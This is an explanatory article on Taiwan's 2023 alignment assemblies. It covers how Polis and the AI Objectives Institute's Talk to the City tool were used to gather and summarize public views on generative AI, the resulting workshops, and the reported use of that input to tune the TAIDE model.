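# Talk to the City in Taiwan: the Ministry of Digital Affairs and the alignment assemblies

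## How Talk to the City works and how it came to Taiwan in 2023

In 2023 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked the public how the country should respond to generative AI. People wrote short statements and voted on them through a website called Polis, and facilitators led two one-day workshops. To present the written comments, the ministry used Talk to the City, a program from an American nonprofit. It uses a language model to sort what many people say into themes.

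Polis is a voting tool, Talk to the City is a summarizing tool, and vTaiwan is a volunteer-run consultation process with roots in Taiwan's civic-technology community g0v. Descriptions of Taiwan's digital democracy often don't distinguish between such tools and processes. Carnegie Endowment (2026), for instance, lists all three as "mass deliberation platforms".

### Who was involved

The ministry opened in August 2022, and Audrey Tang led it as its first minister until May 2024. Tang also chaired the National Institute of Cyber Security, where a team maintained Taiwan's own version of Polis.

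The consultation was part of a wider project of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nongovernmental organization that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang launched in the same month as the ministry. Siddarth had been a social scientist at Microsoft and Huang a research engineer at Google DeepMind. They called their consultations "alignment assemblies". The aim, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley?*, was to make AI serve the public good "by involving the public in defining what 'good' is". The project's founding post, Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, lists Minister Tang as a member of the assemblies team.

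The AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research lab, built Talk to the City. The privacy technologist Peter Eckersley founded the lab, and the entrepreneur Deger Turan took it over after Eckersley died in September 2022, as the privacy association IAPP reported in *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023). Turan did most of the talking in Taipei, but the institute's product page, *Talk to the City*, lists Bruno Marnette as the tool's team lead. In autumn 2023, Marnette was discussing the tool from London with vTaiwan's volunteers. The institute's *Process Card*, a technical description of the tool that it updated in May 2024, lists a seven-person team that does not include Marnette.

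### What Polis does, and where it runs out

A Polis conversation starts with a handful of short statements. Participants vote on them and add their own for others to vote on. One statement from the 2023 consultation, quoted in TIME's *Audrey Tang*, was "AI development should be slowed down by governments".

Polis records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces each row to a position on a map, so that people who vote alike land close together, and a clustering method then divides them into opinion groups. Neither step uses the text of the statements. Polis also ranks statements by "group-informed consensus", which is high only when every opinion group, however small, tends to agree.

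Tang explained the appeal to OpenAI staff in a 2023 meeting, and the ministry published the transcript as *Conversation with OpenAI*. Tang said that if 10,000 people join and all vote identically, they collapse into one point and cannot make a smaller group disappear. This is slightly overstated, since a large bloc still affects the axes that the method computes. Most of the protection for smaller groups comes from the ranking. A government can promise in advance to answer, say, the top three consensus statements, and a large group cannot fill that list with statements the others reject.

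Taiwan first used Polis in 2015, when Uber was using drivers without professional licences and taxi drivers were protesting. Tang told OpenAI that the organizers chose nine opening statements. Three were profile questions, such as whether the person had taken an Uber. Three came from the transport, finance and economy ministries, which could not agree with one another, and three summarized the public positions of Uber, the taxi union and the rural cooperatives. At first, people mostly agreed with bland statements that progress and workers' rights both matter. Tang thought these were useful because they showed good faith, and details followed in later weeks. Uber eventually joined the regulated taxi system and was allowed to vary its prices. *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024) credits the Ministry of Digital Affairs with this consultation, but the ministry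 did not exist in 2015.

By 2023 the people running these conversations had several complaints about Polis. A statement is about as long as a tweet, which leaves little room for reasons. Yen-Lin Huang, who worked with Tang on participation, said that the tool has trouble with more than a thousand statements, and Tang agreed that it does not scale. Participants don't read that many statements or vote on them all. Turan added that results depend too much on which statements come in early. Setting up a conversation also took technical skill, which Tang thought limited it mostly to large organizations.

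Language models seemed like a solution to the reading problem, at least. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) argued that automatic summaries could make new kinds of public consultation possible. It also found that the limit on how much text a model can take in at once significantly affected the quality of the results. Talk to the City partly gets around that limit by working on one small piece of text at a time.

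### From comments to a map of arguments

In autumn 2023, Turan explained to staff at Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs how the program works. The ministry's transcript, *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, is hard to follow in places but gives the steps in order.

The user first imports a data set, either text or video with a transcript. In the extraction step, the user chooses a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, and the model applies it to pull separate arguments out of each comment. The developers supplied prompts that had worked for them. In the run that Turan showed, this step produced 191 arguments.

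The program then converts each argument into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It treats these numbers as coordinates and groups arguments that lie close together into clusters, either in one tier or in two, with smaller clusters inside larger ones. Each argument appears on screen as a dot.

A language model also writes the labels, by answering what each cluster's theme is and what sets it apart from the others. Turan explained that the second question is needed because in a consultation on AI every cluster is likely to be about "the Internet and AI", and a plain summary would give them all much the same name. The report links each argument to its source so that readers can check the model's wording against the person's own. With video, the link opens at the moment when the speaker makes the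 point.

Five comments are enough to see what this does to people's words. All of them are invented, and so are the results.

| Invented comment | Arguments the model might extract | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| "Companies that train AI on an artist's pictures should pay her, and they should publish what they used." | AI companies should pay artists; AI companies should disclose their training data | Training data and creators |
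| "If training data costs money, only foreign giants will build models. Leave it free." | Free training data lets local developers compete | Training data and creators |
| "My aunt wired money to a cloned voice. A machine that phones you should have to say so." | AI callers should identify themselves | Telling machines from people |
| "Put a visible mark on every AI video." | AI video should carry a label | Telling machines from people |
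| "I teach ninth grade and no longer know what homework to set." | Teachers need guidance on AI and homework | Schools |

The first comment becomes two dots, so one person can appear in several places. The first two commenters disagree about payment but share a cluster because they are discussing the same topic. The extracted argument leaves out the aunt, but readers can follow the link to find the mention of her.

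Given the same comments, Polis would produce a quite different result. Suppose illustrators agree with the first statement and reject the second, programmers do the reverse, and nearly everyone agrees that machines should identify themselves on the phone. Polis would show two groups of people and one demand that they share, but not that the first two statements have a topic in common. It would also handle some of the comments badly. A voter who wants disclosure but no payment has no good way to vote on the first, and the teacher's remark is not really something to vote on.

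So a large cluster in Talk to the City means that a subject came up often, not that many people hold a particular view on it. Some of the institute's reports let readers filter arguments by level of consensus, but Turan told the ministry that the consensus figures came from Polis with the data. Turan had considered having the AI estimate consensus where there were no votes, but worried that this would compromise the human input.

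The best figure for the model's error rate comes from Michigan, where the institute interviewed 12 people about life after prison, most of them former prisoners, and had each one check every claim the model attributed to them. Turan and McKenzie report that the interviewees flagged 26 of 529 claims, or 4.9%, as inaccurate, misfiled or due for removal. In the process card, the institute estimates more generally that up to 10% of extracted opinions are redundant or in the wrong place. Such checks are better at catching mistakes in what the model kept than at finding what it dropped. For example, one Michigan interviewee could find no housing after prison, moved into an abandoned house, repaired it over the years and eventually received it from the owner. No version of the report included that story among its quotes about housing.

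### The chat version and the report version

People saw different versions of Talk to the City in 2023. In the early version, a user could pick a cluster and chat with it. The software put the cluster's contents into the model's prompt and asked it to answer as someone holding those opinions might, which made the cluster "a virtual persona of sorts". Tang showed this version to OpenAI before the summer consultation, using data from Polis and Twitter. Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, who had thought it was a clustering program, was surprised. In a September keynote, *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, Tang presented Talk to the City as a "chatroom" for talking with "diverse opinion clusters". The clusters are made up of arguments, though the phrase makes them sound like the groups of voters in Polis.

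The simpler open-source version that the institute released that autumn generated a report with a map, labelled clusters, summaries and links. Turan had left out the chat, partly over doubts about how faithfully it represented people, and the second tier of clusters, which small data sets did not need. Hou, who was preparing workshops for the Taiwan AI Academy, asked in a follow-up meeting whether the public could talk to the model yet, and Turan said no (*Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, published by the ministry).

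Tang's main request was for anyone in the public sector to be able to load data as easily as with Google Forms. The minister called the existing import process "very opaque". The ministry had filmed its two workshops, in Taipei and Tainan, but could not get the video into Talk to the City, so people went through the recordings and summarized them by hand. The transcripts went towards tuning TAIDE, Taiwan's publicly funded language model.

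The program's internal method also changed later. In the pipeline that Turan and McKenzie described in June 2024, the model first reads all the material and proposes a two-level list of topics. It then goes back through each contribution, extracts claims and files them under those topics, and a further pass merges duplicates. In the version Turan showed the ministry, by contrast, the topics emerged from the claims. The newer pipeline also no longer includes embeddings. Processing about a hundred paragraph-long answers usually costs less than $10, according to the process card.

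### The partnership of May 2023

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced on 25 May 2023 that it had become an official partner of the Collective Intelligence Project. According to the announcement, *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has Partnered with the International Organization* (2023), the aims were to build public agreement in Taiwan about what people need from AI and what risks they see in it, and to work on the "alignment problem", which the ministry took to mean keeping AI in line with the public interest. The ministry named OpenAI, Anthropic, the GovLab at Northeastern University and the research network GETTING-Plurality as other partners of the project. The announcement does not list the AI Objectives Institute or mention Talk to the City.

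Tang expected the results to inform policymakers as well as developers. Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, was then drafting a basic law on AI. But the announcement promised only "important information" and did not require anyone to act on it.

The ministry planned to open a dialogue on "Democratizing AI Futures" in July through an Ideathon, a contest like a hackathon but for ideas, and to hold deliberative workshops in August. How the Ideathon and Polis would fit together is unclear. Tang told OpenAI that only people who had submitted an idea, such as a news report from the year 2040, would be invited to the Polis survey, because the effort would improve the quality of what they wrote. The partner's roadmap, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, describes almost the reverse, with the results of the consultation used to "directly structure the Ideathon". It also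 says the findings would enter policy over the following year.

### Four assemblies or two

Late in 2023, Tang told a committee on generative AI that "we" had conducted four alignment assemblies. The ministry's results pages present two consultations, but both numbers are correct because they refer to different things.

Tang lists four assemblies, all pilots of the Collective Intelligence Project, in the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*. The first used Polis around the Summit for Democracy in March 2023. In the second, held with OpenAI in June, 1,000 Americans ranked the risks of AI using another online tool, AllOurIdeas. The third was the only one to consult the Taiwanese public. In the fourth, in October, Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the American public had helped to write. The project has since added a fifth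 assembly, with Creative Commons, to its roadmap.

The ministry ran two alignment assemblies itself, on generative AI in 2023 and on information integrity in 2024. Its overview page, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Alignment Assemblies*, also mentions work with the Taiwan AI Academy Foundation. The academy led its own series, the "AI Assembly", in late 2023, with five workshops and more than 400 participants. This series is easily confused with the ministry's assemblies. It also used Talk to the City, and it is the Taiwanese case study in Turan and McKenzie's paper. *Recursive Public* was another separate project, a pilot with about a thousand people that Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute ran on a grant from OpenAI. According to Jia-Wei Cui of vTaiwan, the Talk to the City report for that pilot drew on its international, English-language track, and the results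 of vTaiwan's own September assembly had not yet been entered into the tool.

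## The 2023 consultation on generative AI

The consultation began in July 2023, when the ministry opened a Polis conversation about generative AI through the Ideathon ideas contest. *Democratizing AI* (Huang, 2023) describes its purpose as collecting the views of Ideathon participants. The organizers also wanted their advice on revising the contest's entry rules, since entrants could now produce text and pictures with AI. The topics people voted on included prizes, Photoshop and trust in government.

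### The online vote

*Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' official report, records that 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements by 1 August, the cut-off for planning the workshops. The average voter judged about 21 statements, a sixth of the total, so the result for each statement comes from a different and sometimes small set of voters. Polis placed 260 voters in three opinion groups and left out the rest, presumably because they had voted on too few statements to compare. Tang said in the September keynote that the team behind Taiwan's Polis had connected it to outside login systems to make sure participants were real.

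The organizers described Group A as caring more about contact between people and expecting AI to change some things. Group B was fairly neutral, and Group C was more optimistic about AI tools. The table shows shortened versions of some of the statements. For the most popular ones, the ministry published only the share who agreed.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content should cite its sources | 95% | – | 145 |
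| It is too early to say whether AI is an opportunity or a threat, but people should prepare | 95% | – | 185 |
| Questions of intellectual property and legal liability need study | 94% | – | 155 |
| Final judgment still belongs to humans | 92% | – | 152 |
| AI standards should take account of different cultures, not one country's views | 88% | – | 171 |
| AI can lighten civil servants' work, but confidential information needs protection | 87% | – | 165 |
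| Contest entries may be generated with AI and finished in Photoshop | 66% | 15% | 178 |
| AI works should have a separate award | 66% | 15% | 48 |
| Things that humans create are more meaningful than AI's creations | 60% | 20% | 163 |
| Fear of new technology is exaggerated, and people can use it without understanding it | 55% | 34% | 185 |
| AI will take the world from a "post-truth" to a "no-truth" era | 42% | 36% | 183 |
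| The government's use of AI in its work is trustworthy | 36% | 35% | 48 |

For the last result, the ministry's English page puts disagreement at 5%, which would make a near tie look like broad trust. The Chinese text in the ministry's working draft of the page, *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, gives 35%. Even with that correction, the figures don't quite fit a group of 48, since no whole number of people out of 48 comes to 36%. The English page also reverses the statement about human work, making AI's creations the more meaningful ones.

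Some figures differ between tables on the same page, though the differences don't change the general picture. A statement against relying on AI alone for security and judgment has 92% agreement among 157 voters in one table and 89% among 77 in another. The statement that civil servants need training before they use AI has 92% agreement in both tables, but with 166 voters in one and 155 in the other.

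Much of the consensus is on statements that few people would reject. For example, 94% agreed that people should approach AI with a positive attitude and learn to use it well. The statements about citing sources and training civil servants are more useful to a policymaker because they call for action. Opinion on the ministry's "divergent" statements was also less divided than the label suggests. Seven of the ten had majority support, and the real splits were over trust in government, the future of truth, and whether AI makes accurate data harder to find.

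A large majority agreed that AI could lighten officials' work, but only about a third of the 48 people who voted on the trust statement said they trusted the government to use it. Because that group was small and different people voted on the two statements, the gap is worth investigating but doesn't establish what the Taiwanese public thinks.

The university team that analysed the votes concluded that most people viewed generative AI positively but wanted controls on some uses. In the Chinese text, this conclusion covers only the participants. The English text describes "two major groups", one happy with AI and one wanting control, but these are two kinds of opinion, and many people held both.

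### Two days of discussion

The ministry's Department of Digital Strategy commissioned the Center for Innovative Democracy and Sustainability at National Chengchi University to run the workshops. The center's recent research had covered public participation in choosing nuclear waste sites, among other subjects. Its staff read the Polis results alongside news and research and chose six themes:

- the government's internal use of AI
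- regulation and oversight
- identifying reliable information
- open data
- intellectual property
- effects on education and human thinking

They drew particularly on the statements that had divided voters, because the votes could not explain why people disagreed.

The first workshop took place in Taipei on 26 August and the second in Tainan on 2 September. Tsung-Tsong Wu, who headed the National Science and Technology Council, attended the second, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*. In all, 95 people took part, most of them Ideathon contributors who had volunteered and the rest invited experts and scholars. Tang told TIME that the organizers invited "the people who raise very good points" online, but the official report does not mention this selection.

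Each day opened with a skit set in a "multiverse of generative AI". In the first scene, an office worker sees a picture contest with an attractive prize and less than ten hours to the deadline. He uses AI to make an entry in under six hours. A reviewer notices the use of AI, finds that parts of the entry come from other people's work without credit, and asks the organizers to disqualify him.

The second scene is set in a junior high school. A student uses AI to write a program that makes his teacher look like the actress Lin Chi-ling, and shares it with his classmates. One of them uses it to make a picture of him crying. His parent sees the picture and storms into the academic affairs office, where the dean is using generative AI to write official documents. The two scenes cover several of the six themes, and the contest scene resembles the Ideathon's problem.

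Participants then sat at six tables, one for each theme. Each table was meant to have six people from relevant communities, two experts, and two facilitators who also brought in the perspective of public administration. Each table had questions to start from. People at the government table, for example, considered what would happen to the civil service if senior officials trained an AI that then trained new recruits. Those at the intellectual property table discussed whether an AI could own copyright.

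In the morning round, people listed what they liked and disliked about AI and discussed its effects on individuals, the communities most involved, society and national government. The groups at each table then reported to one another. In the second round, they looked for solutions and sorted them into laws and rules, strategies and plans, and competition projects. Facilitators, who had rehearsed the process, wrote key words on sticky notes or posters and condensed the discussion into suggestions.

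The published recommendations are therefore the facilitators' summaries, and nobody voted on them. The official report often attributes a view to "most groups" without giving a count. Each city had six tables, so "most" could mean as few as four.

### What Taipei and Tainan recommended

The official English page lists two sets of recommendations without showing which city each came from. The comparison below uses the city labels from the working draft.

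| Issue | Taipei | Tainan |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Settle whether workers or employers gain from the labour that AI frees up | Raise the skills of workers and upgrade whole industries, to stay competitive |
| Traceability | Most groups wanted clearly stated sources and a few saw no need; the government should advise on methods and their drawbacks | The government, or a network of volunteers, should verify works |
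| Labelling | Contest entrants should document their process or the share of AI in their work | Works should carry a compulsory identification code or a mark showing the use of AI |
| Regulation | Hold regular public hearings and encourage companies to set up review committees; some groups wanted stricter rules on personal data | Build a national system of AI rules; one suggestion was for companies to supply databases for government records |
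| AI literacy | Use AI to spread education, but avoid widening gaps in knowledge and access | Teach people to judge whether information is accurate, and offer AI literacy courses |

Participants in both cities wanted to know where AI content comes from, in line with the 95% of online participants who wanted AI to cite its sources. They differed more on who should ensure this. Those in Taipei mostly proposed official guidance, with companies reviewing themselves, while those in Tainan wanted compulsory marks and a stronger role for the state. On labour, Taipei participants asked who would benefit from AI, while Tainan participants asked how workers and industries could keep up.

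National Chengchi University's *International College of Innovation Participates in ‘Democratizing AI Futures’ Social Dialogue* (2023), an article published soon afterwards, describes a similar difference. Owen Lu, an assistant professor, and Tiffany Hsu, a student, used AI to analyse the meeting notes. They found that participants in Taipei talked mostly about ethics, while those in Tainan talked more about practical applications and whether the law could keep up. The recommendations fit this only roughly, since Taipei's include many practical measures. Each session also lasted only one day and had different participants, so the contrast may have little to do with the cities themselves.

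The results on contest rules conflict. Most groups in Taipei saw no need to separate AI entries from others, as long as entrants documented how they had worked. Participants in Tainan wanted separate categories, possibly based on the proportion of AI in the work. In an online vote on a separate award for AI works, two-thirds of the 48 voters were in favour. Most Taipei groups would also accept AI as a contest judge or, more readily, as a coach, provided humans shared in the decisions.

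### What Talk to the City contributed

In the official report, the Talk to the City visualization appears under the online results, and the workshop results have their own section. According to a caption, the AI Objectives Institute made the visualization from the event's open data. The working draft shows a version on the ministry's website, in Chinese and English, titled "What are your thoughts on Generative AI?". It links to the Polis report separately.

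Huang said the program mapped the Polis seed statements and voting results into themes. People who had never opened Polis could browse the comments by subject, in either language, and chat with what Huang called a "virtual collective opinion leader". There is no sign that this map helped set the workshops' agenda; the university team said the six themes came from Polis, the news and research.

Later descriptions give Talk to the City a larger role. Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance*, a case study of the university center's work, says the tool provided "real-time feedback on discussions", which helped participants see opinion groups and keep to the main topics. It says AI text tools produced transcripts and summaries afterwards. PDIS's *Echoes of the Past, Voices of the Future*, a column by Taiwan's digital democracy team, says Talk to the City let people who had missed the workshop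 understand the participants' views. Tang had also used the phrase "real-time" in the September keynote, and told TIME that visitors to the site could deliberate with a record of "online and also offline conversations".

These accounts are hard to reconcile with the ministry's trouble importing the workshop video. Tang raised that problem with Turan in the conversation the ministry published, and g0v's community notes date Turan's visit to Taiwan to the end of October 2023, about two months after the workshops. If the recordings had still not been imported by then, Talk to the City cannot have been analysing the discussions as they happened. The official account of the method mentions tool sheets, sticky notes and facilitators, but not Talk to the City.

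So the record supports the ministry's narrower description, in which Talk to the City presented the online comments. The organizers may have shown workshop participants the map of those comments, but the map would not have given them feedback on their own discussion. The Participedia passage may also describe what the tool can do in general, since it is in the present tense and gives no example from Taipei or Tainan.

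The workshops did use other AI software. Within a week of the Tainan session, National Chengchi University reported that Lu and Hsu had used speech-to-text and summarization programs to pick out the main points and had made word clouds from them. Its article does not mention Talk to the City. The article and Tang's account of summarizing by hand could both be right if people corrected the software's output, but neither source describes this.

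Lu and Hsu also worked with the organizers on "Face Off", an exhibit that turned a participant's selfie into a picture of them in a future setting. It let people try generative AI but was not used to analyse their opinions.

### The organizers' doubts and the claim of legitimacy

According to the official report, over 60% of participants came from digital technology and design, which the organizers thought was because they had recruited mainly through the Ideathon. About 40% of participants were between 18 and 29, and more than 87% were under 49. Men made up 61.1%. About 42% belonged to schools or government think tanks, 41% to companies or civil society groups, and the remaining 17% to government. The report gives no such breakdown for the Polis voters, who had also chosen to take part.

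The organizers placed experts at tables that matched their fields but assigned volunteers at random, so some people had little experience of their topic. The opinions ranged, in the report's words, "from academic and practical to imaginative". The team recommended narrower topics in future, perhaps one occupation or industry at a time. It also suggested sampling participants systematically if an event needed to represent society.

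The team also argued that agreement among citizens is not enough to deal with the problems of applying AI, which call for people with training or direct experience. This fits poorly with Tang's keynote argument that a democratic approach is better than a technocratic one because experts cannot foresee every use or effect of AI. The two positions are partly compatible, since a teacher or illustrator may notice a harm that an engineer would miss but not know how to write a workable rule against it. This supports recruiting people whom AI affects directly, but the organizers acknowledged that not all of their participants were front-line users.

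The organizers also could not promise any effect on policy, because agencies with the relevant powers would have to act on the recommendations. They noted that participants rarely manage to follow what happens after such an event. This worried them because people who spend a day deliberating tend to expect results.

Yet in the same report, the Ministry of Digital Affairs states that the participants "represent the people" and that their contributions can serve as "the legitimate foundation and primary reference for national governance". Participedia repeats the argument and adds that the process "guarantees representation". The organizers' own description of the participants does not support these claims. Ninety-five mostly young people, recruited largely through a contest, cannot represent a country of about 23 million, and the facilitators did not ask them to approve a final text. The Polis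 vote reached more people but did not correct for self-selection.

A more modest claim in the report is easier to accept. The organizers say that the mix of participants suited revising the Ideathon's rules, and that people from different professions could offer a first outline of AI's wider effects. A representative sample matters less for those purposes. The consultation raised questions worth pursuing, such as who benefits when AI saves labour, and produced specific proposals that a ministry could test with a broader public.

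It is hard to say what the participants thought of the consultation. The official report, the press release and the university's article quote no participants on the workshops and include no feedback survey results. The Polis statements record some people's opinions about AI, but not about the consultation. Tang said in the keynote that many participants were encountering AI in a deliberation for the first time, and the official report includes praise for the exchange and empathy that such workshops can produce, but both are organizers' accounts.

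## What was done with the 2023 results, and what the organizers thought of the tool

The organizers could not promise that the workshops would affect policy, but in a press release after the Tainan session, the Ministry of Digital Affairs said it would use the discussions to "adjust the language model" and to develop Taiwan's own AI.

### Tuning TAIDE

Tang later identified the model as TAIDE. The National Science and Technology Council began the project in April 2023 and released a commercial version a year later, according to AI Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted*. The developers started from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on Traditional Chinese text. They then trained it to follow instructions to make a chat version, according to TAIDE's model card. In *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024), the national computing centre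 (NCHC) named writing, summarizing and translation between Chinese and English as the models' strengths.

Tang called the tuning "constitutional". Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 to train a model on written principles, with fewer human ratings of its answers. Developers have the model draft an answer, criticize the draft using a principle and rewrite it, and then train it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and those choices replace human preferences in a further round of training. As an invented example, a principle based on the 2023 vote might read "Prefer the answer that states where its information comes from".

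Turan met Tang and other ministry staff on 25 October 2023. In the ministry's published transcript of the meeting, Tang says they were using the workshop transcripts to "constitutionally align" TAIDE, and agrees when Turan asks whether that means "Anthropic-style". In 2024, Tang said the consultation had "co-created" constitutional documents for TAIDE's training and that people could already download the pilot model. On another occasion, Tang said that the ideas of people in both cities had gone into the tuning, and that the two groups had turned out to have "very different expectations" of AI's role in the community. In another account, Tang mentioned only input from Taipei.

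These statements agree on the main point, but they all come from Tang, whose ministry did not train the model. Tang has explained that the science minister's team trained TAIDE, while a separate setup evaluated it alongside other models. TAIDE's developers presented slides in 2024 that include the heading "Taiwan value alignment". Principles from the workshops would fit under that heading, but the heading alone doesn't show that the developers used any.

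Tang's statements also leave out the principles, the stage of training at which the team applied them, and any measured effect on TAIDE's answers. Measuring an effect would require asking the same questions of versions of the model with and without the tuning. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it is reasonable to accept that the ministry prepared the workshop material for TAIDE, but not that the material changed how the model behaves.

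It is also unclear how much of the material could have become principles. Tang told Turan that when the Collective Intelligence Project turned public input into a constitution, it had to separate recommendations that a model can follow from those about how a company deploys the model. Most of the workshops' recommendations are about deployment or aren't about models at all. For example, tuning a model can't implement recommendations to hold regular public hearings or sort contest entries into categories. The transcripts may have been more useful than the recommendations, since they record people's hopes and fears about AI in much more detail than a list of policies can.

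People had prepared the transcripts by hand, so Talk to the City was not part of this process. Tang gave a different impression in the TIME interview by describing the program and then adding that "with that" one could train new models.

Building a single national model means settling the difference between the cities somehow. Tang suggested to Turan that each city could have its own model, with a third "bridge maker" model to explain one city's core concerns to the other. Tang also imagined a self-service version for communities. A local facilitator would record 10 or 50 people discussing two set questions, upload the video and receive a small add-on for a language model, tuned to that group. The group would correct the model's summaries, which would improve its summaries of their later discussions. A policymaker could run such a model on a laptop to test new scenarios, which Tang described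 as bringing the community "literally on the table". These were all still ideas in October 2023.

### What the ministry asked for

Turan had come to the October meeting to ask which features to work on next. He met Tang again on 3 November, this time with Isabel Hou of the Taiwan AI Academy and Jia-Wei Cui of vTaiwan.

Tang's main request was for easier data import, which suited Turan. He had once been the only computer scientist in a university thesis group on democracy and development, and he wanted a tool that the rest of the group could have used. They agreed to start with uploads of ordinary data files and then add support for YouTube videos that already had captions. Tang predicted that these two features would bring hundreds of civic hackers to the project.

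Turan thought adding the workshop videos would be trivial once someone had put them online. An older, internal version of the program could already process a YouTube link in one click. The files were on "a hard drive somewhere", and Wendy Hsueh of the ministry offered to hand them over. Tang also wanted the program to pick up non-verbal signals, such as signs of sarcasm, but Turan said this would be a whole research project.

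At the time, the program relied on OpenAI's models. Turan offered to make it work with open models that the ministry could run itself, but Tang said this was "not really a priority", because a colleague had already built a server that accepted the same commands as OpenAI's. Tang cared more about an internal trial. Ministry staff constantly held discussions on the chat platform Discord, and Tang wanted them to try the tool on those conversations before offering it to the public, so that they would understand its risks and limitations.

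By 3 November the ministry had access to the program's code. In the ministry's transcript of a meeting that day, Tang says that its local model was probably not good enough to run Talk to the City without further tuning. Falcon-180B, a much larger open model, would be good enough but would cost more. Government guidelines also restricted officials from putting public comments directly into a generative AI system that had not been evaluated and certified, so for the time being the ministry was doing "mostly just internal testing".

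Turan reported that the program could turn a data set into a report and export the contents of each cluster. But he was still asking who would host a shared version. Without one, each group would have to install the program itself. Nobody returned to the workshop videos. In October, Turan had expected to finish the engineering work by the end of the year.

Hsueh said that a public discussion becomes "an invalid discussion" if its results don't feed into government policy. Better software could not address this concern. Tang mostly agreed, but thought that greater trust between the groups would be worth something even without a change in policy. Turan mentioned the more than 20 million comments that American regulators had received on net neutrality, and asked what it could mean for officials to have read them. Summaries might help officials get through the comments, but people would still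 need some way to see which of their ideas had influenced the decision.

### Whether to chat with a cluster

The ministry and Turan disagreed about the chat feature, in which a language model answered on behalf of a cluster. Yen-Lin Huang of the ministry wanted to keep it. She said she would have "more momentum to discuss" with an opinion leader, real or virtual, because people are used to talking to someone with a face. She also suggested that what people said in these chats could be added to the clusters.

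Tang compared the feature to deep canvassing, in which campaigners try to soften people's stereotypes by listening and relating to them, without presenting facts. Tang had used a chat based on Twitter data this way when talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, to help them make peace with people who seemed very different without asking them to adopt new ideas.

Turan liked the idea as research but did not want it in the main product. He asked himself whether the AI would represent a community accurately and answered, "Not necessarily. Probably not." He had also noticed that people didn't know what to ask a cluster. With the Michigan interviews, he had tried connecting people who disagreed on a crux, and found that this "obviously worked". Some of his colleagues worried about how the public would see the feature and had talked him out of using the phrase "in silico deliberation" in a post.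 He proposed keeping the chat in a separate set of experimental extras, so people who distrusted it could still use the reports.

At the November meeting, Turan said that the reports would be of "much higher quality" than conversations with a bot. He wanted a disclaimer on the bot because people would object, "I would never say this." Tang replied that this was "actually a feature" for building bridges, because a paraphrase in a different tone may be barely acceptable to the speaker but may be what gets the point across to the other side. In Tang's view, meeting in the middle always involved some misrepresentation, and the skill was to take steps small enough that nobody felt misquoted. Turan agreed with the goal but wanted to measure whether a model had bridged a disagreement or just found the most watered-down consensus. Everyone agrees that bike lanes are good, he said, but the conflict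 is over whether to take road lanes away for them.

Tang's argument works well for a human mediator, who can say "here is how I might put your view to them" and wait for an answer, but less well for a bot that answers in a group's name when nobody from the group is there to object. The clusters make this worse, because one cluster may contain both sides of a dispute, and a person whose comments are spread over three clusters cannot easily say whether any one of the bots represents them. Turan drew this problem on a whiteboard, with one set of models for the speakers and another for the clusters. Tang preferred the clusters, reasoning that a model has too little information about any individual but does have the context of the discussion.

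Tang's best answer to the accuracy problem was to have people check the bots at a later meeting, where participants could look at the summaries and say, for example, "this robot MP doesn't represent me". Tang also proposed judging a bot on whether it was clear, kept remarks in context, preserved specifics, included diverse positions, accounted for downstream effects and was collaborative, though collaboration might be impossible to measure. Turan wanted to ask such questions of people inside and outside each cluster, since the two groups might disagree.

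Tang had doubts about the tool too, and said in October that without the ability to find cruxes, or even to synthesize them, it was "just a glorified focus group". The reports did not identify or synthesize cruxes, so readers had to work out for themselves which disagreement mattered. Tang also thought Taiwan was a poor place to test bridge-building, because its political divisions were not very wide and a tool for bridging them "seems overkill for many of the issues".

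A later experiment suggests that Turan's colleagues were right to worry about the public's reaction, and that the concern extends beyond chatbots. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, using quotas to make the sample representative of adults. Each respondent read about six tasks in a public deliberation, drawn at random from a list of 12. The facilitator was described as an AI for three of the tasks and as a human for the other three. Respondents then rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good the process would be.

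Interest and quality ratings were 0.30 and 0.29 points lower, respectively, for the AI versions. Both differences are statistically clear but small, at about 15% and 22% of a standard deviation. There was little or no difference among people who saw large benefits or small risks in AI. Respondents were especially hesitant about letting AI process information and arguments, including summarizing content and aggregating opinions, which is close to what Talk to the City does. They rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking.

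The results may not apply to Taiwan, since attitudes to AI differ between countries. The respondents also only read descriptions, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that people who had used AI mediation in another study were satisfied with it. Still, most people decide whether to join a consultation before they have tried its tools. When the consultation is about AI, people who distrust AI are the most likely to stay away, which would make the public look more favourable to it than it is. This is unlikely to have affected the 2023 vote, since people voted in Polis.

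### Plans at the Taiwan AI Academy and in g0v

Isabel Hou wanted to use Talk to the City for the Taiwan AI Academy's own workshops, so that people who had not attended could find out what had happened and continue the discussion online. She was also keen on the chat feature. The first workshop was to be about language models in Taiwan, and she was interviewing people beforehand. She had two transcripts and expected four or five by the end of the following week. She asked whether the public could, ideally by December, question a model that would answer according to the interviewees' opinions. Turan thought a simple version was possible by then.

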